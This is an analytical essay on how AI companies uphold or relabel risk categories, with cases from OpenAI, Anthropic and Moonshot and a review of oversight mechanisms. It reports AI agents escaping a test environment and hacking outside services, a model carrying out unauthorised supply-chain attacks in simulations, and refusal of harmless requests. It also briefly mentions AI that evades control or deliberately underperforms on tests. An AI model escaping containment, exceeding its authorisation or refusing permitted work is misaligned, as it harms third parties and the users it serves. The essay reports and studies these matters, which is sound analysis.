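In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security. The company had never before paused AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

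The results on Astra came soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) give most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
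| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

On 7 August OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level, but it had not confirmed it. If the company had waited for confirmation, it would have avoided 25 days of restrictions. It therefore required little evidence to act on this danger, whereas it took more than four months after publishing its study with MIT to introduce the first break reminders in ChatGPT.

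### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later under the old rules.

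OpenAI stopped only the activities that fell short of its new security rules and let others continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a "significant number" of Astra projects were still paused on 18 August, and that safety research was due to restart first. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the version that OpenAI was about to sell.

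OpenAI can argue that this was enough, because the rule required a halt only until the company had specified its safeguards, and it announced stricter ones on the same day as the finding. But the framework contains a standard for the High level and none for Critical, so outsiders had nothing to compare the new safeguards with. OpenAI decided how much protection a Critical model needs when it already had one and had planned to sell it, which is a bad time to make that decision even if the company gets it right.

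### What outside evaluators found

OpenAI hired Irregular, a security company, to test Astra before launch. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on targets with all their defences in place. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

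OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. They gave Astra a goal and left it to work alone, and after 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours.

The Critical rating depends on attacks against hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a High rating. It chose Critical, which is more restrictive. A Critical rating may also advertise how capable the model is, but if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have published the browser result without accepting the restrictions.

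The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had limited time before the launch and could not complete some of its tests. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", based partly on tests in which it respected explicit restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. OpenAI had added a similar caution to its own report on 9 September.

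### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the company had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July break-in, which doesn't include the cost of delaying Astra. The continuing costs may be larger, since OpenAI estimated that its new checks added about 20% to the computing they covered, or $20 million for every $100 million.

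The delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed the model "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the break-in. Customers could use competing models in the meantime. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI charged the same price for Astra as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, its closest rival.

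OpenAI also made Astra less useful to some of the people who paid for it. When ordinary users asked for a working demonstration of a security flaw, which both defenders and attackers need, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 92% for users OpenAI had vetted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the biological safeguards, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

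These were real sacrifices, though some also served OpenAI's own interests. A model that can break out of a test environment threatens the company's own computers. After the July break-in, another incident would have been much more damaging. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes members of Congress stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that same month. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

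Sam Altman gave a simpler reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The written rule probably helped. OpenAI had named hacking as a danger and built tests for it long before anyone knew which product would be affected. For HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, it had no test that could block release and no rule for handling a bad result.

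### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar choice a year earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that it could. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it would apply its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

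The evidence was inconclusive, and Anthropic could have cited that as a reason to keep the weaker safeguards. An early version of its weapons filters gives some idea of what the stronger safeguards cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that the filters increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

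The low refusal rate helps explain why the company could afford its caution, since most of the cost was computing and it lost hardly any business. The company also loosened its security standard that month, but in 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, it kept the weapons safeguards.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

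Amodei said in a statement on 26 February that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that decisions about lawful military operations belonged to the government, not a supplier. That is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. That label could keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said included similar limits. Anthropic went to court over the label.

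Anthropic had recently reported revenue of about $14 billion a year, so the contract was at most 1.4% of that. The label was a much greater threat, because many large companies sell something to the military. Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and the company competes for researchers who care about such limits. But when it refused, it could not have counted on gaining customers, and both commercial and political pressure favoured giving in. The case is therefore better evidence of conviction than the safeguards of 2025, which upset almost nobody.

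### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

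The timing of that choice mattered because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which it did on 4 November. A company can add a filter to a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If Moonshot thought the danger was serious, it had to act before release.

A model that scores 81% can still help an attacker a great deal, so this was a partial concession. Moonshot also doesn't seem to have lost its position as a result. Raschka (2026) noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on an independent index of AI progress. Companies may find it easier to uphold a category when the product remains competitive afterwards, as it did here.

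### When commercial pressure makes a firm more careful

The commercial pressures described so far mostly give a firm reason to treat a risk as less serious. Commercial pressure can also lead a firm to treat a risk as more serious when someone its income depends on wants that risk reduced.

Business customers have this power because each one brings in a lot of revenue. Take the firm from the earlier example, which would lose 10 by withdrawing a harmless feature and 10 from a missed harm, so it acts only if the harm is more than 50% likely. Suppose a bank that pays the firm 30 would leave after an accident. A missed harm would then cost the firm 40, and the threshold would fall to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. A thousand individual users with the same worry could have the same effect, but only if they all found out about the accident and left.

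Companies that use AI worry that it will delete their files or buy things without permission. OpenAI tested Astra for this and reported that it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. A model that does these things less often is both safer and easier to sell.

Advertisers care about a narrower set of harms. In 2017 large brands pulled their ads from YouTube after some appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube responded largely by tightening the rules on which videos could carry ads. This kept the brands' ads off extremist videos but didn't necessarily stop people from watching them. Meta's focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands followed the same logic.

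Lawsuits can make a firm take a risk more seriously even when the people at risk pay it nothing. About a week after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. It may already have been working on them, so the suit was not necessarily the cause. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra on six dangers to users under 18, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its rules also said that the model should not encourage users of any age to become dependent on their relationship with it. OpenAI's safety framework still does not include emotional dependence, but the company now has a test for it, which it did not have when it released HH.

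However, a company can't pay more than it has, so liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, its model might cause $5 trillion of damage, and delaying the model would cost $10 billion. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it should delay once the probability of that damage exceeds 10/(10 + 5,000), or 0.2%. But it can lose only $500 billion, so its threshold is 10/(10 + 500), or about 2%, which is almost ten times as high.

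Insurers can discourage carelessness by charging careless companies more. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. They can cope with one client's large loss, but not with a single faulty model that harms thousands of clients at once. An exclusion still gives clients a reason to be careful, because they would have to bear the loss themselves. But nobody then prices the risk, so developers have no premium to help them judge how much caution is worth.

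Fear of regulation can make a firm address more kinds of harm than fear of losing customers or being sued, because a legislature can protect people who are neither customers nor able to sue. OpenAI, for example, brought manipulation back into its risk assessments because of new legal requirements. But a company responds to the rules it expects. If lawmakers are worried about hacking, it has a reason to show that it takes hacking seriously. Fear of regulation gives it no such reason for a danger that no politician has mentioned.

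### The risks that benefit

These pressures make a firm more likely to uphold a risk category when the harm happens quickly, has an obvious cause and hurts someone with money or a lawyer. Hacking fits well because a break-in leaves records, the victim is often another company, and a model that hacks other people can also hack its developer. Biological weapons fit less well because no customer has suffered such an attack, but governments fear them and the safeguards annoy few users, so firms still have a reason to uphold the category.

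A firm is less likely to uphold a risk category that costs it money when the harm is slow and spread across many people. If AI makes a million people slightly worse at their jobs over five years, no single customer will cancel a contract over it, and a court would struggle to say how much each person lost. People who live near a data centre or whom an army targets with AI may have no dealings with the developer, so they can't put pressure on it as customers.

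Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects to this ordering. She told ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that talk of existential risk was "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows that a company can sometimes insist on limits in that area. But Anthropic risked losing customers by doing so, whereas it risked very little with its work on weapons filters.

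### Do warnings of catastrophe protect the biggest companies?

Some critics think AI companies take catastrophic risks seriously because they profit from doing so. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. By September 2026 he was blaming calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

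The economics behind the charge are sound. If a new rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. Developers of downloadable models may suffer most, because they can't easily obey a rule that requires them to control what users do. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and has since co-founded a smaller rival, complained in November 2025 that people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that open models would be "regulated out of existence".

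A warning can also work as advertising, since a model that could bring down a power grid also sounds capable of doing an accountant's job. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to appear cautious while they needed money and were preparing to sell shares to the public. When the reporter asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the recent pause in training. The pause had a cost, but the company could also use it as evidence of caution.

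Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, long before a share sale was close. Amodei had answered Sacks more fully in October 2025, pointing out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer for small firms, but a weaker one for a challenger that has just passed $500 million and still has to compete with companies many times its size.

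The critics' theory that safety laws protect the leading companies also does not easily explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. Anthropic gave the bill only cautious support, after lawmakers had amended it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies may have wanted to choose the rules themselves, and a national law written with their help would suit them better than a state law they had not helped write.

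According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit on 18 September 2026 claiming that the companies' leaders had broken competition law by publicly supporting slower development. If competitors agree to hold back better products, customers pay the same price for worse ones, which harms them much as an agreement to raise prices would.

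Chief executives can support the same policy without agreeing to anything, so their public statements alone may not prove collusion. But ABC News reported that OpenAI's representatives had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Whether that is a safety measure or a cartel depends on what they said and whether they would have slowed down anyway. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold such talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the competition experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

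A company can profit from a warning that is also true. The Hugging Face break-in did happen. Irregular and AISI don't sell rival chatbots, and they found worrying abilities in Astra. Moonshot would probably lose customers if America restricted downloadable models, yet it treated hacking as dangerous enough to justify weakening its own product.

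## Which outside checks make it harder to relabel a risk?

OpenAI decided for itself what safeguards a Critical model needed, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without needing anyone's permission. Outside checks can make such changes harder to hide or take some of the decisions away from the company. Medicine has used a few of these checks for decades, but AI companies and lawmakers have tried most of them only since 2025, so we know much less about how well they work for AI.

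### Fixing the outcome in advance

A researcher who measures ten things in a trial can wait for the results and then present the most favorable one as the purpose of the study. **Trial registration** is meant to prevent this. Researchers list their planned measurements in a public database and name the one, called the *primary outcome*, that will decide whether the treatment worked. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

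Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after that date. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison.

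| | Published before 2000 (30 trials) | Published in 2000 or later (25 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If they had been free to report that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

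Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials. Their list of trials shows that 18 of the later 25 had started before 2000, so researchers could only have added those to the new registry partway through. Publicly funded trials may also differ from those companies run themselves, although industry gave money or medicines to at least 23 of the later 25.

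Registration also works better for benefits than for side effects, because researchers know which benefit they hope to find. Merck set the VIGOR trial's cut-off date in advance, and the paper left out three heart attacks because they happened after that date.

AI companies don't have to register their tests with an outside body. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if a model correctly answers 60% of 500 questions about weapons, and the model gets 315 right, or 63%. Staff then decide that 40 of the questions, all of which the model answered correctly, were badly written. Without them, it scores 275 out of 460, just under the threshold. The staff may be right about the questions, but if the company had registered the questions and the threshold beforehand, it would have to justify the deletions to a body with no commercial interest in the result.

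Companies need some way to loosen a rule that turns out to be wrong. Mowshowitz accepts this, since a company that could never relax its rules would never write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar when a release depends on the change.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In a large drug trial, the doctors and the company's staff usually don't know which patients are taking the drug. A data monitoring committee of outside experts does know, and can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse, so people who don't sell the drug judge how much harm is too much. Merck stopped its APPROVe trial on such advice. One trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample tested drugs that doctors widely prescribed to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack. In 1989 its investigators stopped two of the drugs on their committee's advice because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo.

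Until recently, outside evaluators of AI mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside the company could examine training and how staff use unreleased models.

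In October 2026, Anthropic gave six independent evaluators from METR "employee-like" access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

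METR's first report under this arrangement covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The amount affects how a model's risk is classified, because under Anthropic's policy a model counts as "highly capable" if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly through automation. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

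METR itself found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks may be easier to speed up than research as a whole, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. But without access to the private version, outsiders would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to crossing it.

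Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused to give it the full report, citing commercial sensitivity, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Competition therefore still limits what the public can learn about the risk.

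Outside reviewers can also catch weak arguments. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support calling the risk "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, so the review affected the quality of the argument more than the risk's category.

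### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms are narrower than Altman's promise, and Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

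| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

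OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the public will learn nothing from this project about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones that most worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

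Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

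Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Testers had discussed HH's sycophancy in a Slack channel, according to employees. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

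A company can also influence an evaluation by choosing its subject. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle gave the company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it could also let a company release a product before customers hear about the problem.

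### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it will judge. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. The auditors in Moore's experiment were more lenient when they imagined the company had hired them.

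Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace, but evaluators can also have social ties to the companies they check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But none of that criticism has yet prevented an Anthropic launch, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if it did.

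*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. If each developer can choose its own auditor, it can still avoid the strictest one.

### Protection for staff who speak out

An employee may know about risks that an evaluator visiting for six weeks may not think to ask about, but she may stay quiet. The employee in the earlier example spoke up only if she was more than 90% sure of a danger. If the law reduced the harm she would suffer for a false alarm from nine units to four, her threshold would fall to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Even if a law stops the company from firing her, her colleagues may still resent her for delaying their launch.

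Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees at some AI companies whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A tester who thought a chatbot flattered people dangerously would probably not be protected. The law also doesn't cover telling an outside research group, which OpenAI reportedly accused its three dismissed researchers of doing.

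The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason, which would help in disputes where only the company has the evidence. But the directive only protects people who report breaches of the law, and a company can do a lot of harm without breaking the AI Act.

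Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in 2025. It would protect reports of any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover many more harms than California's law.

The evidence that such protection works comes mostly from individual cases. Frances Haugen took Facebook's documents to the US financial regulator and a newspaper, and her disclosures eventually led to the Meta settlement. But staff can report only what they can see, and a company can restrict access after a leak, as Facebook did.

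### Duties to report and publish

A company can quietly rewrite its safety framework if nobody requires it to publish one. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They can still move a risk to a lower category, but they have to disclose the change.

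The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

These laws differ in how far they let a firm choose its own categories:

- *California* requires large developers to cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and AI that evades control. Each company sets its own thresholds for these dangers.
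- *New York's* RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law after amendments. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.
- *The EU's* code of practice adds harmful manipulation to the required list and makes companies search for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. Its examples include risks to public mental health. A company still judges whether such a risk is serious enough to count as "systemic", but it has to explain its reasoning to a regulator.

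The best evidence that these duties affect which risk categories companies list is that OpenAI listed manipulation again to comply with them, although it set no threshold that could stop a product. Companies can also decline to sign the European code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still comply with the AI Act.

A list in a law can go out of date. If Congress had copied OpenAI's list in 2023, companies would still have to track persuasion, but the law would have no separate category for AI that deliberately does badly on tests. The EU's requirement to search for new risks should stay current longer, but it gives companies more discretion.

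Requiring a company to publish every worrying result can also discourage testing, because the company can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. A law can counter this by requiring certain tests or by letting someone else run them.

### Liability and the power to block a release

Liability lowers the threshold W/(W + L) by raising L, so a firm that expects to pay for more of the harm should act on weaker evidence. A regulator with the power to block a release is a stronger check, because the firm's own threshold no longer determines whether the release goes ahead.

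Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would give the US government this power:

| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could be released without approval |
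| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company used a model internally, as well as before release. That would address the fear that companies will keep their most dangerous models for themselves. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, like the break-in at Hugging Face. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

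The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could give a company more room to argue about what counts as dangerous. The original July version aimed to create uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before its term ends on 3 January.

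Besides risk assessments and audits, Dario Amodei's November essay proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In her letter to the British committee, White called this a speed limit that would keep humans involved in AI development. A fixed wait is unusually hard to avoid by relabelling a risk, because it applies even if the company thinks the model is safe, though the company could still argue that its new model isn't "much stronger".

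Regulators can also underrate a risk, as NHTSA did with the Cobalt's airbags, or be too cautious. Suppose an official would get nine times as much blame for approving a dangerous model as for delaying a harmless one. By the same formula, the official would block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if the public would benefit greatly from it. Audits and delays cost small developers a larger share of their income, which is why the original FRONTIER Act set lighter requirements for smaller companies.

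### Harms that no framework lists

Many of these checks would miss a chatbot that makes people emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI said its first embedded assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. California's definition of catastrophe requires a single incident, but dependence develops in one person at a time. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule concerns harm to third parties, and a dependent user is a customer rather than a third party.

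Negligence and consumer-protection law can cover such harms because it doesn't depend on a list of AI risks drawn up in advance. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths, and Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps after states sued. But courts usually act after people have been hurt, and a plaintiff has to prove what caused the injury.

The EU's duty to look for other risks could cover dependence earlier, because dependence can affect public mental health. Grassley's bill could also cover it earlier if an employee had evidence of a specific and substantial danger to health.

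Deskilling is harder for lawsuits and whistleblowers to expose, because a worker who slowly gets worse at a job may have no injury to sue over, and the AI company's employees may not know about the decline. Registered long-term studies would help if researchers named the skill they would measure before they saw the results. To study a company's actual users, researchers would need the company's data, which AI companies have no general duty to share.
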